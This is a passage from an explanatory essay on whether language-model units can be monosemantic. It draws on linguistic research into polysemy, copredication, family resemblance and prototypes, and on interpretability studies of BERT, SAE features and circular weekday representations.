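Trott and Bergen repeated the analysis with another language model, ELMo, and with a larger version of BERT, and added a measure of how similar the two uses were in sensory and bodily experience. None of these changes removed the effect of the boundary. The larger BERT was better at predicting how related people thought two uses were, but worse at predicting their response times, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better measure for this purpose.

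They also tried to recover the boundaries from the distances. BERT's distances correlated with people's ratings of how related two uses were at 0.58 in absolute value. Subtracting 0.4 from the distance when the dictionaries put both uses under one sense, and adding 0.4 when they put them under two, raised the correlation to 0.76. People's ratings agreed with one another at 0.79. When a cutoff in the distance itself replaced the dictionaries in deciding whether two uses shared a sense, the best adjustment of this kind raised the correlation only to 0.59.

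BERT could still contain sense boundaries, because the distance combines all the dimensions of a vector and can hide a difference in one direction. Suppose that two vectors each have length 10 and are identical except in one direction, where one has the value $1$ and the other $-1$. Their dot product is 98, so the cosine distance between them is only 0.02. A later layer could still use that direction to separate the two uses. The experiments therefore leave open whether a network has a unit for each sense of "lamb".

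More recent research also points towards a mixture of categories and degrees. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey covering linguistics, psychology and language models, finds support for a range of hybrid theories. It also finds growing evidence that a word's senses fall along a wide spectrum of similarity, from practically identical to as unrelated as the meanings of a homonym.

Even if the boundaries are real, Trott and Bergen's experiments don't show how many senses a word has. They chose two senses per word in advance, and left out three words for which neither dictionary separated the uses. They also dropped eight words because people had rated uses with supposedly the same sense as quite unrelated. The remaining words were fairly clear cases. The results show that dictionary boundaries tend to match something in speakers' minds, but not that every boundary does, or that speakers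 have 12 senses for a word when a dictionary numbers 12.

The experiments weaken the argument that monosemanticity can't be a standard because meaning is continuous. Uses of "lamb" vary by degree, but people still treat the animal and the meat as different, so whether a unit responds to only one of them is a definite question. With "paint", a researcher would first have to decide whether painting portraits and painting road stripes count as one meaning or two.

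## Regular polysemy: whether an animal and its meat are one concept or two

Unlike "paint", "lamb" shares its pair of senses with many other words. "Chicken", "salmon" and "rabbit" can each mean an animal or its meat, and someone who has never heard of eating seagulls can still understand "he ate some seagull". Linguists call this regular polysemy. It suggests that people might learn one meaning per animal and a single rule that leads from any animal to its meat, rather than separate meanings like those numbered in a dictionary. If a network did the same, a researcher who wanted one unit per concept would have to decide whether "chicken as food" was one concept or a combination of two.

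### Apresjan's definition and the main patterns

The linguist Juri Apresjan defined regular polysemy in 1974. A word with two meanings is regularly polysemous if the language has at least one other word, not counting synonyms, whose two meanings differ from each other in exactly the same way. Otherwise, the polysemy is irregular. "Star" is a common example of irregular polysemy, because no other English word seems to connect its meanings in the way that "star" connects a celestial body with a celebrity.

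Four patterns come up often in the literature:

| Pattern | First sense | Second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and meat | The lamb followed its mother | The lamb needs more salt |
| Container and contents | She washed the bottle | She drank the whole bottle |
| Author and works | She once met Picasso | She owns a Picasso |
| Institution and building | The school hired a new teacher | The school has a leaking roof |

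Some patterns involve more than two senses. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (Haber and Poesio, 2021) lists three senses for "newspaper" (the object, the information and the organisation) and four for "school" (the building, the pupils, the directorate and the institution).

Apresjan's definition counts a word's polysemy as regular if at least one other word shows the same alternation between senses. *Systematic word meta-sense extension* (2023) is stricter. It groups senses under broad headings such as ANIMAL and FOOD, and counts an alternation between two headings as systematic only if a large set of words shares it.

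The phrase "exactly the same way" is harder to define. "Glass" can mean a material or a drinking vessel, and "tin" can mean a metal or a food container. The two words follow the same pattern if we describe the second sense as "a thing made from the material", but not if we describe it as "a thing to drink from". Whether a word's polysemy is regular therefore depends on how finely we describe its senses, much as monosemanticity does.

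### Lists, rules and bundles

The simplest account is sense enumeration, one of the theories that Trott and Bergen tested, in which people store every sense separately. As Falkum and Vicente explain, this makes sentence meaning easy to explain, because the listener just picks one sense for each word and combines them. But the lists can get very long. One analysis of the preposition "over" found nearly 100 uses. The listener also has to choose the senses together, and five words with ten senses each allow 100,000 combinations. A list also doesn't explain how someone understands "seagull" as food the first time, unless people can extend the list by analogy with words like "chicken".

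The philosopher Michael Devitt still defends the list. In *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics* (2021), he argues that a speaker usually selects one of several meanings that the language already encodes, and the hearer has to detect which one. He thinks this best explains the regularities in how people use polysemous words, and that the psychological experiments don't undermine it.

In a second account, each word has one stored basic sense, and rules derive the others. Copestake and Briscoe, in *Semi-productive polysemy and sense extension*, apply this to "grinding", in which a noun for a countable object becomes a noun for a substance. A general grinding rule covers "rabbit" when it means the remains of a rabbit run over by a lorry, and more specific rules cover "rabbit" when it means meat or fur. The rules also apply to "seagull" without requiring a new stored sense.

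Copestake and Briscoe argue that these rules belong to particular languages and aren't just general reasoning about which things are related. They resemble the rules for adding endings to words. In English, someone can drink a bottle or, with an ending, a bottleful. In Spanish, the noun for a fruit usually changes gender when it refers to the tree, so an olive is *aceituna* and an olive tree is *aceituno*.

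A related proposal is that all senses of a word share a core meaning. One group of psychologists suggested that the core of "rabbit" might include being animate, being a farm animal, being edible and being meat. Foraker and Murphy objected that no use of the word has all four properties, since a running rabbit isn't meat and a cooked one isn't animate. The core could still be smaller, perhaps just the species, but then something else has to supply the rest of each sense's meaning.

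James Pustejovsky's *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) puts much more information into each word. An entry has four roles, which Pustejovsky calls qualia. For "book", the entry would record:

- what kind of thing it is (the formal role), an object that carries information;
- what it consists of (the constitutive role), such as pages;
- what it is for (the telic role), reading;
- how it comes about (the agentive role), by someone writing it.

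Words can inherit this information from one another. In Copestake and Briscoe's computer lexicon, which uses qualia, "novel" inherits its purpose, "read", from "book". "Dictionary" inherits everything from "book" except the purpose, which is "refer to" instead.

Pustejovsky handles the two senses of "book" with a dot object, a special type written *physical object • information* that joins two types in one entry. The sentence determines which type matters, so "book" refers to a physical object when it is on the coffee table and to information when someone finds it interesting. Animals and meat don't need a dot object if a grinding rule can turn one into the other.

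The third account also keeps the senses together, but attributes their connection to what people know about the world. Marina Ortega-Andrés and Agustín Vicente set it out in "Polysemy and Co-predication" (2019). People know that a school is an institution that usually has a building, employs staff and teaches pupils. The senses of "school" are parts of this knowledge, and because the parts depend on one another, hearing the word activates several of them at once. The rest of the sentence then makes one of them more prominent.

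Timing experiments give some support for keeping related senses together. *Polysemy and word meaning* reports that related senses remain active together for at least 750 milliseconds, whereas a homonym's unwanted meaning quickly fades. But the psychologists who ran these experiments acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether a word's meaning is a rich bundle of senses or an abstract core that leads to them.

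### Copredication

Linguists use the term copredication for sentences that apply two descriptions to a single use of a word, when the descriptions seem to need different senses. In "Lunch was delicious but took forever", which Falkum and Vicente discuss, the food was delicious and the event took forever. A heavy but boring book is heavy as an object and boring as a text.

Copredication is a problem for the view that "book" expresses two separate concepts. If a speaker has to choose one concept for each use of the word, the book in "The book is heavy but boring" is either an object or a text, and one of the adjectives doesn't fit. The sentence should then produce zeugma, as "port" did with the ship and the bartender, but it sounds normal.

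Treating "book" as one concept creates a problem with counting. Suppose a shelf holds only three copies of *Emma*. Someone packing to move house has three books to carry, but someone listing the novels they have read can add only one. If a book were a single kind of thing, the number of books on the shelf should not depend on why someone is counting. Dot objects deal with the grammar of such sentences, but it is unclear what sort of thing in the world could be both a text and a copy of it.

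In "Copredication and Property Inheritance" (2017), the philosophers David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor argue that "book" has one meaning, which applies to both copies and texts. A copy of a boring novel is itself boring because it inherits that property from the text, much as a restaurant can be noisy because its customers are. "The book is heavy but boring" can therefore describe one ordinary object, the copy. We can count the books on a shelf in two ways because context can restrict the conversation to copies or to texts.

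This reply resolves much of the puzzle, and it shows that copredication alone can't prove that a word has two senses. But it needs an account of which properties a thing can inherit. "The lamb was playful and delicious" sounds like a grim joke, so a plate of lamb apparently doesn't inherit the animal's playfulness. Yet "The lamb was grass-fed and delicious" is unremarkable in a restaurant review, even though only a living lamb can eat grass, perhaps because what a lamb ate affects how its meat tastes.

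"Lamb" is thus a less clear case of copredication than "book", although both words show regular polysemy. The philosopher Nicholas Asher uses the term "logical polysemy" only for regular polysemy whose senses combine easily in tests like these. Passing the tests doesn't establish how many concepts a word expresses, since a word with a single sense would pass them too.

### Chickens and sheets of glass

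Rabagliati and Snedeker approached the problem by studying how speakers avoid ambiguity. Earlier, Victor Ferreira and colleagues had asked people to describe objects in a scene. If the scene contained a large and a small flying bat, speakers almost always said which they meant. If it contained a flying bat and a baseball bat, they were much more likely to say just "bat". Speakers probably notice that two things fall under one concept before they choose a word, but may not notice that two different concepts share a name until they have said it.

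In *The Truth About Chickens and Bats* (2013), Rabagliati and Snedeker used this difference to study polysemy. People named pictures aloud, and sometimes another picture with the same name was also in view. The pair might be a live chicken and chicken as food, in regular cases, or a sheet of glass and a drinking glass, in irregular ones. Saying only "the chicken" or "the glass" would leave a listener unsure which picture the speaker meant.

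Rabagliati and Snedeker found that people avoided an ambiguous label when its senses followed a regular pattern, as with "chicken", but often used it when the relation was idiosyncratic, as with "glass". They concluded that the two senses of "chicken" share a common meaning, while people store the two senses of "glass" separately. If so, neither a list of separate senses nor a single core meaning is the right account of all polysemous words.

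The conclusion fits the results, but regularity may not be the cause. A chicken and its meat may be closer in meaning than a window pane and a tumbler, and Foraker and Murphy's results already suggested that closeness matters. To separate closeness from regularity, an experiment would need irregular senses that are close in meaning and regular senses that are far apart.

A shared meaning also doesn't make the live bird and the food interchangeable. "Chicken" covered both pictures, so people added a description to tell them apart. This is compatible with Trott and Bergen's finding that people slow down when they switch between the animal and the meat.

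### The same patterns in other languages

*How concepts and conventions structure the lexicon* (Srinivasan and Rabagliati, 2015) tested whether speakers derive regular senses from concepts that people everywhere share or whether each language invents its own conventions. Other languages should have much the same senses as English in the first case and differ widely in the second. The study used 27 English patterns and 29 native speakers of 14 other languages, including Hindi, Turkish, Korean and Vietnamese.

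The survey took each person about four hours. For the animal pattern, participants translated "chicken" in a sentence about the bird, then judged whether the same word could appear in a sentence about the meat. They repeated this for several words in each pattern, including English exceptions such as "cow". They also judged new cases, such as whether someone eating a newly discovered animal called a "dax" could say "The dax is tasty". Srinivasan and Rabagliati then checked bilingual dictionaries for further senses.

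Almost all the patterns appeared in the other languages too, but the senses within a pattern sometimes differed. For example, a language might use its word for glass to name a different glass object. This makes sense because people make many things out of glass, so a learner who knows the material can't predict which object the word will name, while one who knows that a chicken is an animal can predict which meat "chicken" will name. Srinivasan and Rabagliati found that this variation was related to how readily people extended a pattern to new words. English speakers accept "seagull" for the meat but not "a plastic" for a plastic object.

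They concluded that people learn senses as conventions, but that some relations between senses are easier to grasp, so the same patterns develop in many languages. Their sample may make languages look somewhat more alike than they are, because all the participants knew English and lived near two American universities. The study also started from English patterns, so it couldn't measure how many patterns other languages have that English lacks.

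The use of an animal's name for its meat has exceptions. English speakers don't normally say that they ate pig or cow, because English already has "pork" and "beef". Linguists call this blocking or pre-emption. German can add *Fleisch* ("meat") to an animal's name instead of using the bare name. And "chicken" can't mean an egg, even though a chicken's eggs are an important fact about it.

These exceptions show why we can't count concepts by counting words. English has separate words for a pig and its meat but uses "chicken" for both the bird and its meat. It would be strange to conclude that English speakers have two concepts in the first case and only one in the second. The same relation probably connects chickens to their meat and pigs to pork, and a network that represented this relation could use it in both cases.

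### Two hundred features or 102

Suppose a language model handles 100 animals, each of which can be alive or food. An interpreter could use a dictionary with a separate feature for every sense, such as "living chicken" and "chicken as food", which would need 200 features. A dictionary with one feature for each animal, plus "alive" and "food", would need only 102.

In the smaller dictionary, each sense is a sum of two directions:

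$$\text{living chicken} = d_{\text{chicken}} + d_{\text{alive}}, \qquad \text{eaten chicken} = d_{\text{chicken}} + d_{\text{food}} .$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the shift from the animal to its meat, $d_{\text{food}} - d_{\text{alive}}$. The chicken direction cancels out, so the shift for lamb must be exactly the same, even though the representations of chicken and lamb are in different places. With the larger dictionary, the two shifts could differ, because the direction for "lamb as food" could be anywhere.

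The saving grows with the number of aspects. With $n$ animals and $k$ aspects, the first scheme needs $nk$ features and the second needs $n + k$. Adding fur as a third aspect would bring the first to 300 features and the second to 103. A newly discovered animal would then need three more features in the first scheme but one in the second.

An SAE might learn the 200 features even if the network used the 102, just as it might learn a "red square" feature in Smith's example of coloured shapes. Testing for parallel shifts in the network's own activations would be a better way to find out which scheme it follows.

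Real shifts are unlikely to be exactly parallel. Chicken as food is associated with nuggets and lamb with mint sauce, so each may need its own correction. The second scheme would still be a useful description if the corrections were small compared with the common shift.

### Tests for a common shift

Li and Armstrong (2023), in *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy*, looked for common shifts in BERT, the model that Trott and Bergen used to measure distance. They studied five patterns: animal and meat, container and content, location and organisation, artifact and information, and process and result. For each sense of a word, they averaged BERT's vectors for the word across sentences that used that sense. The animal pattern had 26 words, with an average of 34 sentences each.

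Some of the sentences came from film and television subtitles, which three assistants labelled by sense. The assistants couldn't consistently assign a single sense to about 30% of these lines, mostly because the lines were ambiguous. For example, "Go get the chicken" could be an instruction to a farmer or a cook.

Li and Armstrong first measured the angles between the shifts for different words. They found this method easily disturbed by the peculiarities of individual words, so they relied mainly on analogy questions. One question asks which sense is an animal, like the living salmon, and is also similar to chicken meat. The answer should be the living chicken. Each candidate sense $s$ gets the score

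$$P(s \text{ is an animal sense}) \times \cos(s,\ \text{chicken meat}) .$$

The probability comes from a simple classifier trained on the other words in the pattern, excluding chicken and salmon. The cosine measures similarity. With invented numbers, a living chicken might score $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, a living salmon $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and lamb meat $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. If the difference between animals and meat were specific to each word, the classifier would have learned nothing useful about chickens and the method would often fail.

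It worked significantly better for all five patterns than for homonyms or for a random mixture of polysemous words. Accuracy also varied between patterns, which Li and Armstrong took as evidence that regularity comes in degrees. Measuring the angles gave the same overall results, but a few comparisons were no longer statistically reliable. Li and Armstrong's follow-up, *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy via Sense Analogy Questions* (2024), reported the same main findings and showed that the classifier and the similarity measure both contributed to the accuracy.

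More surprisingly, a classifier trained on one pattern helped with the others. Li and Armstrong suggest that many patterns may go from a concrete sense to a more abstract one, as from a book to its contents. This explanation is less convincing for meat, which is as concrete as the animal it came from. But if different patterns do share part of their shifts, "alive" and "food" may not be the most basic directions, and even a dictionary of 102 features would be larger than necessary.

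These results support the second scheme, with one reservation. BERT's vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, and sentences about eating chicken resemble sentences about eating lamb. The common shift could therefore come from the change of topic, not the change of sense. Homonyms don't control for this, because their meanings don't differ by the same two topics. A better control would use words that keep the same sense in both topics. "Onion" presumably means the same in gardening books and recipes, so if its vector shifted just as far in the same direction, the shift would be weak evidence about regular polysemy. Pairs like "pig" and "pork" would show whether the shift remains when the word changes too.

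*A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models* (Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo, 2025) tested whether models can extend metaphorical patterns to new words. One such pattern uses the name of a body part for part of an object. The study compared new senses that fit a pattern, such as the knee of a chair, with established ones, such as the tongue of a shoe, and with senses that follow no known pattern, such as the "curry" of a games controller.

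For each of 190 English sentences, they measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word in its context. Sentences that people had found less acceptable tended to have higher surprisal. The strongest correlation between acceptability and surprisal was $-0.78$, for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and much larger model, reached $-0.65$. Both models distinguished new senses that follow a pattern from those that don't.

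Both people's ratings and the models' surprisal depended less on how many words follow a pattern than on how consistently words with the first sense also have the second. If 80 out of 100 such words do, the consistency is 0.8. People rated patterns of low, medium and high regularity differently, but the models' surprisal didn't reliably separate medium from high.

So language models learn something that applies across words, as the second scheme suggests. But surprisal measures only a model's predictions. The model may accept "knee" because it resembles "leg", without representing "part of an object" as a separate direction.

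Bruera, Zamani and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables*, describe changes of sense by degrees instead. They asked 25 people to rate nouns in phrases such as "open the book" and "explain the book" for concreteness and for how strongly they involve sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Across 25 nouns, the ratings for concreteness, sight and touch fell the most between the concrete sense and the abstract one. People can interpret this common shift without a separate entry for each sense. Models that represent words in context predicted the ratings better than older models with one fixed vector per word, but could still improve considerably.

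### Which units would count as monosemantic

The two schemes give opposite verdicts on the same units:

| A unit that responds to | If each sense is one concept | If each animal and each aspect is one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, alive or as food | Covers two concepts | Monosemantic |
| Chicken as food only | Monosemantic | Combines two concepts |
| Any animal as food | Covers 100 concepts | Monosemantic |

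The chicken unit in the earlier network A takes the same value for the bird and the meat, so it fits the second scheme. Someone who tested it only against a dictionary's senses would call it a failure, even though it has a single function.

A causal test could show whether a particular network treats an animal and its meat as one concept or two. A researcher could calculate the average shift in activation from animal to meat for lamb, salmon and rabbit, then add it to the activation for a living chicken. If the model began to predict "oven" instead of "coop", its later layers would be using a food variable that applies to many animals. If the shift worked for those three animals but not for chicken, the network would probably have a separate representation of chicken as food.

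Li and Armstrong's results make the first outcome more likely for animals, but it may not hold for every word. A network might combine "chicken" with "food" and still need a separate feature for a drinking glass, because nothing about glass as a material determines that the word should name a tumbler. For "book", it might have one feature for the object and another for the text, and it would need both to represent a book that was heavy but boring. Each feature could be monosemantic even though a single use of the word involves both.

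## Graded categories: whether a unit that responds by degree can stand for one concept

A live chicken and a roast chicken are both clear cases of "chicken", even if it is hard to say how many concepts they involve. Many categories have unclear cases too. People hesitate over whether a tomato is a fruit, and most find an apple a better example of a fruit than a coconut. Units in a network also respond by degree. A unit that takes the value 8 for apples, 5 for coconuts and 1 for tomatoes might stand for one concept that applies more or less well, or it might mix several.

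### Games and family resemblance

On the classical view, a concept has a definition, a set of properties that all its members share and nothing else has. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein used the example of games to argue that some concepts have no such definition. Chess has a winner, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall doesn't win anything. Tennis needs skill, while some card games need only luck. Wittgenstein called the way games are related "family resemblance", because some members of a family share a nose and others a way of walking, but no feature is common to them all.

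In a chain of items with the properties AB, BC, CD and DE, each item shares a property with the next, but the first and last have nothing in common. This is awkward for interpretability, because a unit that responded to the whole chain would look polysemantic.

### Fruit, cups and borderline cases

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea in "Family Resemblances" (1975). They chose six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with 20 items in each, and asked 400 students to list the properties of some of the items. A property's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its properties' weights. If 15 of the 20 fruits had seeds and 12 were sweet, a fruit with both properties would get 27 points from them.

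These scores closely matched people's ratings of how typical each item was, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. Four of the categories had just one property that all 20 items shared, and the other two had none. The five most typical fruits had 16 properties in common, while the five least typical had none. The items may also have shared properties that people thought too obvious to list, but a property like "is a physical object" wouldn't distinguish fruit from other objects.

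William Labov studied the edges of categories in "The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings" (1973). He showed people drawings of cup-like containers, whose widths ranged from one to two and a half times their depth, and asked them to name each. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", with no sharp break. When Labov asked people to imagine the container full of mashed potatoes, they switched to "bowl" at narrower shapes.

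James Hampton connected the two findings in "Polymorphous Concepts in Semantic Memory" (1979). He collected the properties that people used to describe eight everyday categories, then had others judge which items had those properties and which items belonged to the categories. People accepted an item more readily the more of the properties it had, and borderline items had an intermediate number. Hampton later proposed that people compare an item with a prototype and accept it if the similarity passes a threshold. If the threshold varies a little between people and occasions, people will agree that an apple is a fruit but disagree about a tomato, because its similarity to the prototype is close to the threshold.

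### Four things called prototypicality

These experiments measured different things, although people often describe all of them as showing that categories have prototypes. Geeraerts (1989), in *Prospects and problems of prototype theory*, separates four properties that a category may have:

- some members are better examples than others;
- its edges are unclear;
- it consists of overlapping senses, with the typical members where most of them overlap;
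- it has no single definition, even though speakers feel that the word has one meaning.

The last clause is there because a word like "port" also lacks a single definition, but only because it is ambiguous. Geeraerts's examples show that the four properties can occur separately:

| | Bird | Dutch *vers* ("fresh") | Red | Odd number | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
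| Unclear edges | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overlapping senses | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One felt meaning without a single definition | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

A robin is a better example of a bird than an ostrich, but an ostrich is still definitely a bird. Red fades into orange, yet it may have a single definition, such as "more like the colour of blood than like the colour of grass, the sky or the sun". By contrast, speakers feel that *vers* ("fresh") has several meanings. News can be fresh in the sense of recent without being fresh in the sense of untainted, whereas nobody would say that a penguin both is and isn't a bird.

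The last "yes" for "bird" is debatable, since every living bird has feathers and no other living animal does. But Geeraerts's main point doesn't depend on it, because "red" and "odd number" are enough to show that a category can have better and worse examples without having the other properties.

### Odd numbers

The result for "odd number" comes from Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman's "What Some Concepts Might Not Be" (1983). They asked people to rate examples of categories from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Some categories were like fruit, and others had strict definitions. The number 3 averaged 1.6 as an odd number, while 447 averaged 3.7. People were also quicker to confirm that good examples belonged to a category, even when the category had a strict definition.

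Armstrong and colleagues then asked directly whether something could be an odd number to a greater or lesser degree. Everyone said no, then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. So graded ratings don't show that membership itself is graded. The linguist George Lakoff suggested, and Geeraerts repeats, that the ratings differ because people tell whether a large number is odd from its last digit, which gives the numbers below 10 a special role in the procedure.

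Likewise, a unit whose activation was 9 for the number 3 and 5 for 447 could still stand for "odd number". The difference might reflect how common each number is in the training text or how easily the network recognises it as odd. A graded response therefore can't show that a unit stands for a graded concept, let alone for several concepts.

### A unit with no common cue

A single unit can represent a family-resemblance category with very little machinery. Suppose that it receives four cues, each either 1 or 0, for whether an activity involves competition, skill, luck and rules. It gives each cue a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 2.5:

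$$h = \text{ReLU}(c_{\text{competition}} + c_{\text{skill}} + c_{\text{luck}} + c_{\text{rules}} - 2.5) .$$

The unit responds to any activity with at least three of the cues:

| Activity | Missing cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Luck | 0.5 |
| Snakes and ladders | Skill | 0.5 |
| Patience | Competition | 0.5 |
| Racing to catch falling leaves | Rules | 0.5 |
| Poker | None | 1.5 |

No cue is common to all five activities, but any two that activate the unit share at least two cues, because each can lack only one of the four. The unit responds three times as strongly to poker as to the rest, which matches Rosch and Mervis's finding that typical members have more of the category's properties.

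Lowering the threshold to 1.5 lets any two cues activate the unit. It then responds at 0.5 both to a sudoku puzzle (skill and rules) and to two children betting on which raindrop will reach the bottom of a window first (competition and luck), even though these examples share no cue. Poker, which has all four cues, gets 2.5.

An observer who saw only the sudoku and the raindrops would probably call this unit polysemantic, while one who also saw chess, patience and poker would be more likely to recognise a loose category of games. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of them is right. If the four cues were whiskers, fur, wheels and headlights, a unit with the same weights and threshold would respond at 0.5 to both cats and cars, and hardly anyone would call that one concept.

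The two cases differ partly because plenty of activities combine competition, skill, luck and rules, while very few things have both whiskers and wheels. The images that Olah and colleagues generated to activate the cat-and-car neuron did combine the two, as this arithmetic would predict. Intermediate cases alone aren't enough to make one concept, though. If they were, Cruse's chain from blondes to marshmallows would give "like" a single sense. It also matters whether later layers use the unit's response in the same way for the sudoku and the raindrops, or rely on other units to separate them.

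Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) propose a similar account of neurons in language models in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. They treat a neuron's category as built from the categories of neurons in the previous layer, and expect inputs to be most alike where several of those categories overlap. Similarly, the game unit's strongest examples would all resemble poker, so a description based on them would leave out sudoku.

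### Whether weak and strong activations mean the same

The game unit's strength gives later layers the number of cues present. In a real network, strength might instead reflect how intense a property is, the network's confidence that it is present, or interference from other variables. In notes Anthropic published in July 2024, Chris Olah proposes that scaling a representation should change only its intensity, and that changing its meaning should require changing its direction. On this view, weak and strong activations of a feature represent different degrees of the same concept.

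Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script gives some support to the idea that a unit that responds by degree can stand for one concept. Almost everything that activates it strongly is in Arabic script, but only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are. The script is so rare in the training data that even these weakly activating tokens are about 190 times more likely than usual to be Arabic. The weak activations are therefore better described as weak evidence for Arabic script than as evidence for something else. But if the feature is treated as a detector of Arabic script, three quarters of them are mistakes.

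Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found a different pattern in neurons. They took texts with labels, such as news stories about the world, sport, business or technology, and recorded each neuron's activation on each kind. For a given neuron, the activations for each label formed roughly a bell curve, and in the neurons that mattered most for a label, the curves for different labels often overlapped only a little. The method assigns a concept the range

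$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma] ,$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation for that concept and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For a perfect bell curve, this covers almost 99% of the concept's activations.

To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues tried to make models fail on one label while leaving the others intact. They set chosen neurons to zero, either on every input or only when the activation fell within the target label's range. In Llama 3.2 3B, both methods reduced accuracy on the target news category by about 93 percentage points, while accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points with the first method and 48 with the second. In GPT-2, on a task with 14 kinds of encyclopedia article, accuracy on the other categories fell by 15 points with the first method and 1.5 with the second. They report a similar advantage for ranges with SAE features.

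Zeroing only part of a neuron's range changes fewer activations, so we would expect some of the advantage anyway. The ranges are also wide. If the activations for two labels follow equally broad bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart, zeroing one label's range also zeroes about 69% of the other's activations. This may help explain why Llama's accuracy on the other categories still fell by nearly half.

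Different concepts can occupy different ranges of a single quantity. A thermometer reads mostly low in winter and high in summer, with some overlap, but it measures only temperature. A neuron that tracked how technical a text was could likewise separate texts about sport from texts about technology without standing for either topic. It is also unclear whether the chicken unit in network B, with its values of 4 and 8, stands for separate concepts or measures a single quantity.

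A researcher could test whether a unit represents a single quantity or several concepts by raising its value in small steps. If the text became steadily more technical, the unit would probably represent a single quantity. If the model behaved as though the text were about sport over one range, business over the next and technology above that, with no common quantity behind the changes, the unit would be polysemantic even though only one concept was active at a time. Haider and colleagues' examples don't fit a simple typicality scale. For one neuron, the stories nearest the average for technology were plainly about computer chips, while those near the top of its range mixed technology with business.

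Making units respond all or nothing wouldn't settle what they stand for either, because a unit that is always 0 or 1 can still respond to both cats and cars. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model whose units take values $v$ between 0 and 1. Oskin penalised intermediate values by adding up $v(1-v)$, which is largest at 0.5. At first this made many units useless, because a unit that is always 0 avoids the penalty without detecting anything. After Oskin also required each unit's value to vary, 78% of the inputs to the units in one kind of layer were decisive detectors, and the model performed as well as a conventional one. Gradual responses are therefore not essential for a good language model.

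### Circles of days

All these cases assume that a concept lies along one direction and varies only in strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for variables that need more than one direction. They count a two-dimensional variable as irreducible only if it can't be divided, however its axes are rotated, into independent coordinates (like latitude and longitude) or a mixture of alternatives that never occur together (like breeds of dog). Independent coordinates are excluded because a network could store them as two separate variables.

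They grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and examined each group. In GPT-2 and another language model, Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. An idealised version puts day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right) .$$

On a straight line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, but on a circle they are neighbours. Moving forward two days on the circle is the same rotation from any starting day.

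To check that models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 right, and 125 of 144 similar ones about months. Engels and colleagues then moved the representation of the day to another point on the circle, replacing everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, the change shifted the model's answer almost as well as replacing the layer's entire activation with one for the other day.

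A single direction captures only part of such a circle. If Monday is at the point $(1, 0)$ and a ReLU unit reads along that direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday each score about 0.62, and the other four days score zero. An interpreter who labels the unit "Monday" might mistake its weaker activations on Tuesday and Sunday for less certain cases of Monday. A second direction is needed to separate Tuesday from Sunday, because the unit gives them the same score.

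### A ring or seven spokes

The circle could represent continuous time, or it could just be a convenient arrangement of seven separate days. In the same Anthropic notes, Olah suggested testing whether a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, as it should if the representation is continuous. Engels and colleagues found something like this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

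Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them to be small. Adding a clock time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the representation up to halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two days.

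Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour barely changed near each day, then changed quickly between one day and the next, roughly as expected if the days were seven separate states. At a late layer, its behaviour changed more smoothly, as in an earlier study that had treated the circle as continuous. They think the late result is weaker evidence of how the model represents days, because changes made so near the output affect the predicted words fairly directly.

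In their test of uncertainty, a weaker activation seems to represent the same day with less confidence. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation mostly stayed aligned with one of the two days, but moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. It was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the two days were equally likely than when the sentence was definite about one day.

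This is good evidence that the weekday circle works as seven states, although part of the step pattern arises because there are seven separate weekday words. A researcher could reasonably look for one unit per day and treat the circle as a fact about how the days are related. But weekdays favour this conclusion unusually well because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

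### Curves without natural stops

A character count can take far more values than the day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, so the word "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it has to count the characters itself.

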